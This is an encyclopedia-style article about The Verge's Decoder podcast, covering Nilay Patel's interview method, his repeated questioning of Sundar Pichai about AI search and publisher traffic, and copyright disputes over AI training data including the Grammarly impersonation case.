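# Decoder with Nilay Patel: its interviews with AI and technology leaders

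## What Decoder is and how its interviews are made

*Decoder with Nilay Patel* is an American podcast from The Verge, a technology news site that started in 2011. Patel, the site's editor-in-chief, has hosted the show since November 2020. He interviews people who run companies, most of them in technology, and the officials, reporters and critics who deal with those companies. An interview usually lasts about an hour, and The Verge publishes a transcript. AI came up only occasionally in the first year but in most episodes by 2026. By then, Patel regularly asked the people who build and sell AI how it affects search and the web, who should be paid for the material that AI models learn from, and whether the industry's promises about money, jobs and safety are credible.

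Patel earned a law degree from the University of Wisconsin in 2006 and joined the gadget site Engadget in 2008. He used his legal background there to explain complicated cases in everyday terms, according to *Nilay Patel*, a biographical note from Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre in Colorado. He left in 2011 to help found The Verge and became its editor-in-chief in 2014. His interest in copyright law matters for the AI interviews. In notes to a November 2026 episode, published by The Verge, Patel recalls deciding to become a copyright lawyer while at college, when the RIAA, the record industry's trade body, was suing young people for downloading music through Napster. His guest on the episode, Mitch Glazier, had been a young lawyer on the RIAA's side of those cases.

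### From Recode Decode to the present show

Decoder took over the feed of Recode Decode, a podcast that the journalist Kara Swisher had hosted for five years and 539 episodes. A feed is the channel through which podcast apps deliver new episodes to subscribers. According to The Verge's episode list, Swisher signed off on 1 July 2020 and asked listeners to stay subscribed for something new. Patel's trailer followed on 27 October and his first episode, with the investor Mark Cuban, on 10 November. Swisher's interviews are still in the feed, and The Verge still lists her 2019 conversations under Decoder's name. This is why some reference lists date the show to July 2015, and why most of the 940 episodes listed in one directory are hers.

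The early guest list was broad, even odd. In the first year Patel interviewed the chief technology officer of the tractor maker John Deere, the head of marketing at Cadillac, and the inventor of an outdoor griddle that Patel had discovered on TikTok and bought. A March 2021 episode with the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose dealt with office automation.

In February 2024 Patel announced a second weekly episode, on Thursdays, in which reporters and outside experts would explain a subject in the news. The show had already released two episodes in most weeks of March 2023, according to The Verge's list, partly because of a series on companies more than a century old. In 2025, guest hosts filled in for months while Patel was on parental leave. They included Alex Heath, who covered the AI companies for The Verge, and the video maker Hank Green. Late that year, the producer Nick Statt announced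 on The Verge's *Decoder* page a YouTube channel with a new full-length interview every Monday.

Interviews with chief executives now make up a minority of episodes. Of the sixteen episodes that The Verge lists between 2 April and 26 May 2026, seven were conversations with the head of a company. The others included discussions with Verge reporters, two interviews with authors of new books, a repeat and a listeners' mailbag. In November 2026, only one of eleven episodes had a sitting company chief as its guest, George Arison of the dating app Grindr. Much of the rest covered politics and breaking news, including the governor of New Jersey, a nationwide halt to air travel and the resignation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

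Patel also uses the feed for essays that he reads to the camera. The best known, a nineteen-minute essay from April 2026, is about what he calls "software brain", the habit of fitting the whole world into algorithms, databases and loops. He thinks it helps explain why the technology industry is so much more excited about AI than the public is. *Why The Verge's Patel is ranting on his podcast* (Roush, 2026) reprints his defence of the form. Patel says he would have written these pieces as columns ten years ago, but a column alone no longer has an impact: "You have to stare at the camera and do it." He wants to turn all the reporting and conversations into ideas that people can grapple with. The interviews therefore inform the argument he makes in his essays, and when he questions an AI executive in 2026, he has already published his view. He does revise that view. The April essay grew out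 of his sense that AI's results can be verified in software and hardly anywhere else, but by September he was saying that the line between software and other fields had become "a little blurry".

### How an interview runs

Guests tend to come on the show when they have something to announce. Satya Nadella's interview about Windows 11 came out the day after Microsoft unveiled it in June 2021. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, talks to Patel each May around Google I/O, the company's developer conference, and Uber's Dara Khosrowshahi comes to the studio when he is in New York for his company's yearly product event. The company gets an hour of attention in launch week, and Patel gets access to people who are otherwise hard to book, though he then has to spend part of the hour on the launch.

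He finds other guests by looking for large firms that few people think about. He introduced the head of UL Solutions, which tests products for safety, as running one of the "hidden-in-plain-sight companies" he likes to examine on the show. Some interviews quickly follow the news. Patel interviewed BuzzFeed co-founder Jonah Peretti days after Peretti agreed to sell the company. He recorded the interview for the episode on Huang's troubles two days before release, then had to redo his introduction minutes before the episode went out because Huang had just resigned.

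Patel records the opening, a short monologue, after the conversation. He introduces the guest, explains why the company matters, previews the arguments to come, and ends with some version of "Here we go." In the introduction to Decoder's *Google's Sundar Pichai talks Search, AI, and dancing with Microsoft* (2023), he also lists subjects he ran out of time to raise, including Google's plans for AI metadata.

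Patel asks nearly every executive the two Decoder questions: how is your company structured, and how do you make decisions? Regular listeners expect them, and presumably the guests do too. Hundreds of managers have answered them, so listeners can compare companies, and sometimes the answer becomes the main subject of the interview. James Daunt of Barnes & Noble explained his rescue of the bookseller almost entirely through structure. He let each shop choose its own stock and stopped publishers from paying for good positions on the tables. Eugen Rochko, who started the social network Mastodon, had to explain why a decentralised project had a chief executive at all, and he and Patel seriously discussed the phrase "benevolent dictator for life". The question about structure matters more at AI companies than at most others. OpenAI's structure let a handful of board members dismiss Sam Altman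 in 2023, and Helen Toner, one of the four who voted to do it, was a guest in November 2026.

Besides asking about structure, Patel presses guests on whatever their company is in trouble for. He opened an interview with Chuck Robbins, who runs the network equipment maker Cisco, by asking whether data centres should go into space, given how many towns are fighting to keep them out. For the Grindr episode, he collected questions from the audience and told Arison that one listener had called the app "iconically bad".

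Patel and his producers talk about these interviews as something a guest can win or lose. On 30 April 2026 they released a mailbag episode called "How to win — or lose — Decoder", in which Statt hosted and Patel answered criticism from the audience. Much of the criticism concerned two recent interviews. In "Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me", which The Verge lists under 23 March, Patel interviewed the head of Superhuman. In the other, he asked Sarah Personette of Puck, a media company that gives its star reporters equity and a share of revenue, how an influencer's incentives fit with the rules of journalism. Patel had a stake in both subjects, as the person Superhuman had impersonated and as the editor of a publication that competes with Puck. This probably sharpened his questions, and it gives listeners reason to check the guest's side of the story elsewhere.

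The last step is the transcript. According to a note on The Verge's transcript of the 2023 Pichai interview, the staff "lightly edited" it for clarity. The note on its transcript of an episode in which Hank Green interviews Patel mentions editing for both length and clarity. Such transcripts are good sources for what a guest argued, but the recording is safer for checking the exact wording of a disputed sentence or showing that a guest did not mention something.

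### Pichai in May 2026

The Pichai interviews best show what the method produces because Patel has repeated them. He interviewed Pichai in 2023, then again in 2024 and 2025, published by The Verge as *Google's Sundar Pichai on AI-powered search and the future of the web* and *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on the next phase of AI*. By the 2025 interview, Patel was calling the meeting a bit of a tradition. He counts the interview released on 26 May 2026 as the fifth year.

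In 2023, Patel's question about company structure focused on Google's AI research. Google had long kept two groups: Google Brain, inside the company, and DeepMind, a London laboratory owned separately by Google's parent, Alphabet. Pichai had just merged them into Google DeepMind, and Patel asked why he had made that decision and how he had carried it out. It was too early to know whether the merger would work. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication for online marketers, reports that when Patel asked about structure again three years later, Pichai described the reorganisation that followed the release of ChatGPT. The merger was at its centre, and weekly reviews of AI products had become part of how the company ran.

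An answer like this is informative up to a point. Outsiders can confirm that the merger happened and see that products now follow research more quickly. From the weekly review, they can learn how the chief executive spends his time, which is a fair guide to what he thinks is urgent. But they cannot learn from an organisation chart or a meeting schedule how Google decides which team gets scarce computing power, or whether an objection about safety or accuracy is strong enough to delay a launch. The second Decoder question is meant to draw this out. Its answers are harder to check, because they come from the person who makes the decisions, and executives have every reason to describe their own judgement as orderly. Better evidence on decision-making tends to come from former insiders such as Toner, or from court testimony.

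Patel has recently added a third question, whether AI could do the chief executive's own job. He raised it with Pichai, and three weeks earlier the title of the Khosrowshahi episode mentioned replacing Uber's drivers "and himself" with AI. It's a good question for people who sell automation. They speak readily about other people's work, and this question requires them to say which parts of a job they know well a machine could and could not do.

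### Which AI leaders have come

Google's leaders have appeared most often. Besides Pichai, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came on in the summer of 2023, soon after the merger. Microsoft's Nadella returned in February 2023 to talk about search, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, followed in 2024.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been represented by people other than their chief executives. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, spoke for OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, also appeared that year, but chiefly as head of his own start-up, Sierra. Anthropic's product chief, Mike Krieger, was a guest in 2024, and its employee David Hershey came on in 2025 to discuss a new model and the state of AI agents. David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI laboratory, was also a guest in 2025. Patel was away for these four 2025 interviews, so either Heath or the Verge reporter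 Hayden Field hosted each one.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic do not appear as guests in The Verge's listings for the second half of 2025, April and May 2026, or November 2026, though the show has discussed them and their companies. In April 2026 the investigative reporter Ronan Farrow spent an hour on whether Altman can be trusted, and in November Field and Patel devoted an episode to whether Anthropic could keep putting safety first once it had shareholders to answer to. Patel has questioned Google's chief executive year after year, so listeners can compare his promises with the results. For OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders make the largest claims about AI, listeners depend more on deputies, reporters and people who have left.

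### What the owners have at stake

The companies that have owned The Verge do business with AI firms and are also in court against them. Readers need three terms to follow the disputes. *Referral traffic* is the visits a website gets from links elsewhere, such as in search results; publishers turn those visits into advertising income and subscriptions. *Training data* is the text, images, audio and video from which an AI model learns. *Fair use* is the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts apply it case by case, weighing four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it was taken, and the effect on the original's market.

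Vox Media, which owned The Verge from its launch until 2026, licensed its publications' content to OpenAI in 2024. The following year it joined other publishers in suing Cohere, a Canadian AI company, for using their articles without permission. Penske Media, the publisher of *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google in 2025 over AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows above its ordinary search results. Penske argues that Google builds these answers from publishers' reporting and so removes readers' reason to click. In June 2026 Penske agreed to buy The Verge and several other Vox Media titles, and placed them in a new subsidiary called PMX.

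When Patel interviewed Pichai that May, he asked about Google Zero, his name for the point at which Google sends websites no more visitors. Penske was by then Vox Media's largest shareholder and was already suing Google on much the same grounds. Patel had been asking about the web's future for years before the lawsuit, so it can't have prompted his interest, but his employer gains if the public comes to share his view of Google. The OpenAI licence could encourage gentler coverage of OpenAI, but there is little sign that it has, since the episodes with Farrow and Toner were about as unfriendly to Altman as the show gets.

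On air, Patel is most open about personal ties. He told listeners that Joanna Stern, a guest in May 2026, was a co-founder of The Verge and one of his closest friends, and he made his old grudge against the record industry the starting point of the Glazier interview. The material accompanying each episode gives less space to corporate ties. The published notes to the Farrow and Toner episodes do not mention the OpenAI licence, and those to the May interview with Pichai do not mention Penske's lawsuit. On 30 November 2026, the credits still described Decoder as part of the Vox Media Podcast Network and did not mention the new owner.

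## Google, Microsoft and the future of web search

### The day of the new Bing

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine built on a model from OpenAI. A few hours later, Patel briefly interviewed chief executive Satya Nadella on Microsoft's Redmond campus for *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search*. Nadella called search the largest software category and said it worked only half the time. The new Bing would be an "answer engine" that let users type a long question in ordinary language, read a written answer based on search results, and then continue in conversation.

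Nadella made no promise about market share, telling Patel, "Every day, I just want a few users." Bing already earned about $11 billion a year from a very small share of searches, so each additional user would add to Microsoft's profit, while Google had to defend every user and all of its margin. In the line people remember, Nadella called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and said he hoped it would come out and show that it could dance, "and I want people to know that we made them dance."

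Patel spent much of the interview on how Bing would affect websites. He asked why anyone would click through to The Verge's list of the ten best gaming televisions if Bing wrote its own. Nadella answered that Bing's answers linked to their sources and that readers would want to dig further. He argued that a search engine may use other people's pages only because it sends them visitors, so Microsoft would "live and die" by its ability to get publishers' work seen. When Patel asked whether Microsoft tracked the traffic it sent out as a performance measure, Nadella said "100 percent".

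Google did have to change its product. Three months later it showed the Search Generative Experience, a trial version of search that placed an AI-written answer above the links. It turned the trial into AI Overviews in 2024 and added AI Mode, a conversational form of search, in 2025. Microsoft was only part of the reason. Fortune (2023) reported that Google had been on a "code red" since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, before the new Bing existed. When Patel repeated Nadella's dancing remark on Decoder in May 2023, Pichai joked that Nadella had said it partly so that Patel would ask him about it. He added that Google had started on the new search the year before and that the rest was "noise". In 2026 he was franker about the pressure, telling Patel that "Search needed to move faster, and Search was split across many leaders," according to Search Engine Land, a trade publication. Google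 put the product under one executive, Elizabeth Reid.

But Bing did not take Google's users. In October 2023, Nadella testified in the US government's antitrust case over Google's search monopoly. When a lawyer asked about his earlier optimism, he attributed it to "the exuberance of someone who has like 3% share" and hopes for 3.5%, as quoted in Axios' *Microsoft CEO decries "vicious cycle" of Google search dominance* (2023). He now feared that AI would strengthen Google, which paid to be the default on phones and could also get exclusive access to the content that AI models need. *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance* (Oreskovic, 2023) contrasted his testimony with his triumphant tone eight months earlier.

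But Nadella had a reason to be modest in court. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023), from The Decoder, an AI news site unrelated to the podcast, points out that if Microsoft had sounded confident, it would have helped Google's defence. Market share is a better test than his testimony. Google had 94.3% of the US market among traditional search engines in March 2026, up from 92.1% in December, according to figures from the research firm Datos in MediaPost's *Search Is Alive*.

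Such figures leave out chatbots, to which Google may be losing ground. Silverio (2026), in *How Is AI Really Impacting Google?*, concludes that AI has expanded the search market but reduced Google's share of it. Google's search revenue was still growing in the third quarter of 2026, but growth had slowed for the second quarter in a row, and Alphabet's shares fell 13% after the results. So the threat Nadella described was real, but it did not come from Bing.

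Google earns money from advertising on its own results pages, even when a search sends no one to a publisher. Its revenue therefore doesn't measure how websites are doing. Patel's questions to Pichai have mostly been about the visits publishers lose this way.

### Google Zero

Patel was already using the phrase "Google Zero" in 2023. In May 2024 he told listeners that he had talked about it "a lot over the past year" and had been asking the heads of web and media companies what would happen if their Google traffic went to zero. He says the idea came from his own paranoia. Every other large source of The Verge's visitors had grown and then shrunk, and Google was the last big one left, for The Verge and for almost every other site.

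In his introduction to The Verge's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI-powered search* (2024), Patel describes a scenario in which Google answers questions itself and fewer people click through to the sites behind the answers. People then have less reason to publish anything new on the web, and cheap AI-generated spam fills the space. Eventually the AI systems run short of good pages to summarise. Patel thinks this should worry Pichai as well as publishers, because Google would be damaging its own supply of material.

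Some small sites had already lost their Google traffic by 2024. Patel named HouseFresh, which reviews air purifiers, and Retro Dodo, which covers old video games. Both said that the traffic had gone to zero and that their businesses were doomed.

Large publishers now plan for it too. Roger Lynch, chief executive of Condé Nast, which publishes *Vogue* and *The New Yorker*, is preparing the company for a future without search traffic. Search once brought in most of its visits and now brings in 25%, PPC Land reports, yet revenue rose in 2025 thanks to subscriptions, events and licensing. A site without famous magazines to sell, such as one that reviews air purifiers, would struggle to do the same.

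### Pichai's answers from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 Patel asked Pichai whether Google would keep sending as much traffic to other websites as it had in the past. Pichai did not give a forecast. He said that some people only want an answer, such as whether it will rain in New York tomorrow, but many come to explore or read reviews. One design goal was to make sure that they "experience the richness of the web", so the AI answers would show plenty of links. He also conceded that the web "is not at the center of everything like it once was", because of mobile phones and video.

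A year later Google was showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, and a trade body for news publishers called the effect on traffic "catastrophic". Patel asked Pichai whether he had expected that reaction. Pichai recalled headlines from 2010 declaring the web dead, and similar fears when people moved from desktop computers to phones. Patel's two examples of ruined websites did not persuade him either. He said a restaurant that loses customers can't conclude that people have stopped eating, because another restaurant may have opened next door.

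This time, though, Pichai offered evidence as well as good intentions, telling Patel that links inside an AI Overview get higher click-through rates (the share of times a link is shown that someone clicks it) than links outside it. Patel replied that no public data supported this and asked whether Google would release any. Pichai said that Google had the right incentives because it would "pay a price" if website owners stopped getting value from it. Search Console, the tool that shows site owners how their pages perform on Google, did not separate clicks on AI Overviews from other clicks. Patel asked whether Google would commit to separating them so that outsiders could check Pichai's claim. Pichai called it a good question for the search team and added that the more detail Google gives, the more people design their pages to suit the system.

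That is a problem for a search engine, but it hardly justifies withholding totals, because knowing how many clicks all AI Overviews produce together would not help anyone push a page up the rankings. The exchange is the best support for the charge that Pichai was evasive in the 2024 interview. Patel nearly makes this charge in his introduction, where he notes that Pichai never said how the change would affect the people whose work is on the web.

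Still, Pichai made a testable claim about clicks in the interview, and said that Google had sent more traffic to the web over the previous decade. He admitted that hallucination, the tendency of AI models to state false things, was unsolved and "in some ways" an inherent feature. He also agreed that OpenAI would have broken YouTube's terms if it had trained a model on YouTube videos. Even a chief executive's vague answers can be useful later, because they show what the company was unwilling to promise.

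Patel's 2025 interview, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on the next AI platform shift*, followed the launch of AI Mode, which the same trade body called "theft". Patel asked whether the effects on the web were playing out as Pichai had expected. Pichai began by saying that Google's crawlers, the programs that collect pages for its index, had found 45% more web pages than two years earlier. Patel wondered whether AI had written them. Pichai said that machine-generated pages did not explain the increase, but gave no breakdown.

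If the total number of clicks stays flat while the number of pages grows by 45%, the average page gets about 31% fewer clicks. Pichai came close to saying this when he told Patel that Google was sending traffic to a wider range of sites and that "someone may individually see less". Patel again asked for public data showing that the AI features sent out more traffic than the old results page. Pichai instead described the traffic as "higher-quality", judging partly by how long people stayed on the sites they visited. He had moved from discussing the click-through rate of individual links to the breadth and quality of traffic overall, neither of which a publisher can check from outside. He was also vague about the future, promising that in five years Google would still be "sending a lot of traffic out to the web".

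Pichai was much firmer about politics. President Trump had complained about his search results, and Patel asked whether Google would ever adjust the rankings for him. "No," Pichai said, adding that "no person at Google can influence the ranking algorithm". Patel then turned to AI Mode, which writes its answers. Some of Google's competitors had changed their chatbots' answers by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives, and Patel asked whether Google would do that under political pressure. Pichai replied that ranking was "sacrosanct", but he did not expressly extend that promise to the wording of AI answers.

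In 2026 Patel asked Pichai whether publishers were right to plan for no search traffic. PPC Land lists this among the questions that Google has historically deflected, and calls the interview one of Pichai's more candid. Pichai talked about publishers' growing subscription businesses. Search Engine Land objected that he and Patel never discussed why so many publishers had turned to subscriptions, which was that they could no longer rely on search.

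In 2024, Patel handed Pichai his own phone and tried a search for "best Chromebook", a type of inexpensive laptop that runs Google's software. At that point Google wrote an AI answer only if the user pressed a button, and the answer offered things to consider rather than a winner. Pichai defended this restraint, saying that the ordinary results were maybe a better first look. Patel replied that it was a very small step from his pressing the button to Google pressing it for him. When Patel brought up the search again in 2026, Pichai conceded that the result was "probably more opinionated than it should be". This matters to a site like The Verge, which reviews laptops, because a reader who gets a firm recommendation from Google has much less reason to open the review.

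### Clicks and visits since AI Overviews

The best-known independent test of how AI answers affect clicks is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, from July 2025. Pew used the browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. In April 2025, it had an outside service rerun all 68,879 different Google searches they had made in March to see whether Google produced an AI summary, which it did for 18% of them. Pew then looked at what each person had done after the original search.

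| What people did after a Google search | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link inside the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Even counting the links in summaries, people clicked on about 9% of visits to pages with a summary, against 15% of visits to pages without one. This doesn't directly contradict Pichai's 2024 claim, which compared a link inside the summary with a link outside it. The link inside could well attract more clicks while the page as a whole sends fewer people to other sites, but publishers care about the total.

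Google rejected the study, citing "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reported. Its objection to the method has some merit, because Pew collected the summaries weeks after the searches and could not be sure what people had seen. More seriously, the two groups of searches differed to begin with. Google wrote a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of those with one or two words. Someone who asks a factual question may want a quick answer and leave without clicking anyway. Part of the gap must come from this difference, but Pew's design can't measure how much.

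By Pew's numbers, Google and publishers could both have been right in early 2025. Summaries appeared on fewer than one search in five, so even if they caused the whole gap, the loss across all searches would have been roughly 7% of clicks. Growth in the number of searches, which Pichai says Google was seeing, could have made up for that. The loss would grow as Google showed more summaries.

Publishers' own numbers have become much worse since then. As late as August 2025, Google could cite data from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for news sites. Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* reported that search had supplied 19% of those sites' traffic in July, more than in January 2019, with total volume up slightly. But Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* reported that page views from Google Search had fallen 34% between December 2024 and December 2025. Either most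 of the drop came late in the year or the two analyses covered different sites. AI chatbots were not yet sending enough readers to make up the difference.

Among the publishers that Chartbeat measures, search traffic fell over two years by 60% for small ones, with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). The complaints of small sites therefore reflected a uniform trend, at least in this group, though Pichai had told Patel in 2024 that he wasn't sure they did.

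The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism found a similar fall of 33% in the year to November 2025, across more than 2,500 news sites. According to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*, this data also came from Chartbeat, so it isn't independent confirmation. The institute surveyed 280 media leaders, who expected search referrals to fall by a further 43% within three years. That is a forecast by worried people, but it shows how widely Lynch's assumption has spread.

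Later figures from 2026 show the same trend. Southern (2026), in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*, reported Chartbeat's numbers for the third quarter and warned that a lower share does not by itself mean fewer visits from search. The share can also fall because other sources grow. In Southeast Asia, for example, search lost five percentage points in the second quarter while social platforms rose from 19% to 26% of page views, according to PPC Land.

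A count of actual visits avoids that problem. In November the large online publisher Ziff Davis disclosed that its unpaid Google referrals had fallen by about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). It also pointed to a new AI report in Search Console, the tool that Patel had asked about two years before. Ziff Davis's comparison used impressions, the number of times a site appeared in AI results, rather than the clicks Patel had asked for.

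On the day of the US midterm elections that month, Google showed live results and a box of news stories where it would otherwise have shown AI Overviews. Goodwin (2026) reported in *Google Search clicks to news publishers rose 8x on Election Day* that clicks to news publishers rose eightfold and the click-through rate went from 2.6% to 6.3%. The higher rate accounts for a factor of about 2.4, and the rest came from many more people searching for news. Interest in the election probably also raised the click-through rate, since people following a close race want more than a summary. The episode suggests that page layout matters a great deal to publishers, but it doesn't prove how much of the loss AI Overviews cause.

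Google maintains that the total volume of clicks has been "relatively stable", in Reid's words, and its senior vice president Nick Fox told the BBC that "the web is thriving". *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) includes both statements and lists losses at individual publishers. The owner of the *Daily Mail* told British regulators that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89%. That is the worst case it could find, and publishers who want regulators to act have reason to choose such cases. Google has just as much reason to choose a flattering total, and its total covers the entire web, including shops, forums and video sites, so clicks could hold steady overall even if news sites lost a third of theirs.

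Only Google has the data to settle this, and it has still released very little. On the current evidence, publishers' losses are large, and AI answers are very likely one of the main causes. Pichai's claim about the web as a whole could also be true, but after four years of interviews nobody outside Google can verify it. Under pressure from the UK's competition regulator, Google made one concession to publishers, a wider option to keep their pages out of AI Overviews and AI Mode. Opting out may not bring readers back, since Google can still answer from someone else's page. American courts have been less helpful to publishers, and a federal judge has dismissed Penske's antitrust claims.

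### Kevin Scott's case for the web

In The Verge's 2025 interview *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on how AI can save the web*, Scott proposed that websites run their own AI search, so that people and AI agents could query each site directly. A search engine currently needs an indexed copy of the whole web, which is so expensive to build and update that there are only two main indexes, Google's and Microsoft's. Most smaller search engines rent Microsoft's. If every site could handle queries directly, a new search service might not need an index at all, and publishers would have more control over how their work reached readers. Patel saw demonstrations and thought they were an obvious improvement on most sites' own search boxes. But the proposal has made no visible difference to the search market, and Google was as dominant as ever in March 2026. Sites would also need a reason to answer questions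 from agents that bring them no readers, a problem Patel had raised with Nadella in 2023.

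## Copyright, consent and payment for training data

Publishers that lose visitors to AI answers could try to recover the lost revenue by charging AI companies for their articles. Few of those companies asked permission before collecting the text, pictures and music they trained their models on. Patel therefore keeps asking their executives whether they had permission to use this work and who gets paid for it.

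Patel admits that he "was not the world's best copyright lawyer", but he knows the precedents and uses them. Google copied millions of books without permission to make them searchable, and showed small versions of other people's photographs in image search. It defended both practices in court and won, because judges found that a snippet or thumbnail served a different purpose from the original and did not replace it. Patel's follow-up questions often apply the same test to AI, especially whether it harms the market for the original. One example is his 2023 question to Nadella about The Verge's list of gaming televisions. Nadella promised links, in effect offering visits to the site as compensation.

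Patel also separates what a model produces from what went into it. If a music generator produces a recognisable Beyoncé song, that song may infringe copyright. The company that made the generator may also have infringed earlier, when it copied her recordings to train the model. Patel thinks the training claims matter much more. A company can block an offending song, but it can't easily remove the recordings' influence from a finished model.

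### Whether training is like reading

In 2024 Suleyman described content on the open web as "freeware". When Patel raised the remark on Decoder later that year, Suleyman said that an AI could learn from public pages much as a person does, and that the courts would settle the grey areas over the next few years. Patel objected that a publicly available page can still be under copyright.

Shishir Mehrotra, the chief executive of Superhuman, used the same comparison in The Verge's *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me*. He asked what should happen if a person reads a book, learns something and then talks about it. Patel replied that most humans "cannot infinitely scale to create trillions of dollars of enterprise value" from one book. A great many people usually have to buy a book for it to create that much value. Mehrotra called this "a very fair argument".

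In June 2025, two federal judges in California disagreed about whether competition from AI output counts against fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, and likened the authors' complaint to objecting to schoolchildren being taught to write well. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison, because no schoolchild can help millions of people produce competing books. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, discussed this theory of harm, called "market dilution", in which AI output may crowd out an author's work even when it copies no passage from it. Chhabria expected many fair-use defences to fail because of it, but Meta won because the authors who sued it had offered no useful evidence of such harm.

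The AI companies won both rulings on training, but a judge has supported Patel's argument about scale. That argument is strongest where the copy competes directly with the original. In February 2025 another judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used material from the legal database Westlaw to build a rival research tool. Ross's tool did not generate text, so the ruling is only a partial guide to chatbots. All three rulings came from trial courts, so other judges need not follow them. Suleyman was right that the courts would take up the question, but an AI company loses little by waiting for them if it can keep selling the model in the meantime.

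Anthropic still had to pay because it had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, and Alsup ruled that fair use did not cover keeping those copies. The company settled for $1.5 billion. A judge gave final approval in July 2026 and set aside about $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company that buys a printed book and scans it can train on it without further permission, and the author gets the royalty on that one copy if it was bought new.

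### What a single work is worth

In a September 2024 interview with Alex Heath for The Verge, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg gave a reason for not paying for training data. He said that individual creators and publishers tend to overestimate the value of their work to an AI model, and that if they objected, Meta could leave it out without much effect on the result.

Zuckerberg is probably right about any one book or website, since a model trained on trillions of words would hardly be worse without it. But the same is true of every other work, and if all of them were removed there would be no model. The owner of a single book therefore has almost no bargaining power, while the owner of a huge catalogue has a good deal. The Anthropic settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, far more than Zuckerberg's reasoning would suggest. But Anthropic was paying to avoid a potentially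 ruinous verdict over piracy, so the figure isn't a market price for training. American law allows damages of at least $750 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement is wilful.

AI companies are less relaxed about the use of their own material. After Pichai agreed in 2024 that OpenAI would have broken YouTube's terms if it had trained on its videos, Patel told him that website owners felt the same way about Google. Pichai said he understood how emotional the change was for creators, and pointed to music tools Google was developing with artists. He did not say whether Google owed anyone money. The Decoder's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai just gave the most evasive interview* fairly lists copyright among the subjects on which he replied without answering.

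Suleyman has a similar difficulty with distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In May 2026 he told Semafor that Microsoft was building its own models with "zero distillation", because taking this shortcut means you have "stuffed your model full of somebody else's knowledge". A newspaper could say the same about training on its archive. Suleyman's complaint is different, since he was warning customers that distilled models are a technical dead end, but both complaints assume that the knowledge belongs to someone.

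Adobe tried to avoid the dispute by training the first version of Firefly, its image generator, on licensed photographs from its own stock library, openly licensed pictures and works out of copyright. It then sold Firefly to businesses as commercially safe. Patel interviewed Adobe's chief executive, Shantanu Narayen, in May 2024. In the episode notes on The Verge, Patel wondered what it means when the company whose tools so many artists use sees creative work as "a step in a marketing chain".

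Adobe's approach has advantages, since contributors to its stock library had signed an agreement and received some payment, and customers had less reason to fear a lawsuit. But many of those photographers had uploaded their work before image generators existed, so they had hardly given meaningful consent to this use. A month before the interview, Bloomberg reported that about 5% of Firefly's training images were themselves AI-generated, some of them with Midjourney, a rival that had not licensed its own training data. In December 2025 the author Elizabeth Lyon sued Adobe, alleging that it had used a dataset containing pirated books to train SlimLM, a small language model for working with documents. Her allegation is unproven and concerns a different product, but both episodes show how hard it is to keep unlicensed work out of training data that several parties have handled.

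### The Grammarly interview

In August 2025 the writing assistant Grammarly released Expert Review, a feature that generated advice on a user's draft and presented each suggestion as inspired by a well-known writer or editor. Months later, reporters discovered that they were among the experts, who included Patel, Stephen King, the journalist Julia Angwin and the late critic bell hooks. Grammarly had not asked any of the journalists for permission. Its parent company, by then renamed Superhuman, first let people opt out by email, then withdrew the feature.

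Angwin sued on 11 March 2026. She had learned from another journalist's reporting that Grammarly was using her name, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026). About a month before the interview, Mehrotra had agreed to come on Decoder for a general conversation about AI and software, and he kept the appointment. He apologised and called Expert Review a bad feature for both users and experts.

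Before he brought up Expert Review, Patel asked Mehrotra his usual question about decisions, and Mehrotra described a procedure for gathering opinions so that teams avoid groupthink. Patel then asked whether it had really never come up that people would be angry about the use of their names. Mehrotra said that a product manager and a couple of engineers, in a company of about 1,500 people, had built the feature. He said it met a real demand, because people already ask ChatGPT and Claude what a writer they admire would think of their draft.

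Then Patel asked how much Superhuman should pay him for using his name. Mehrotra replied that anyone who uses a writer's work should credit it and link to it. Patel asked again, and Mehrotra said that Superhuman should not impersonate people and had not done so. When Patel asked a third time, Mehrotra said Patel could one day build his own AI editor on Superhuman's platform, which offers a 70/30 revenue split. The Present Age's *Sloppelgängers*, a newsletter article that also counts three attempts, says what Mehrotra revealed was worse than the feature itself. That seems harsh, since he did eventually describe a way for experts to earn money. But he never named a sum for having already used Patel's name, and Patel pointed out that he was being asked to find a new business because AI companies had taken his existing work without paying.

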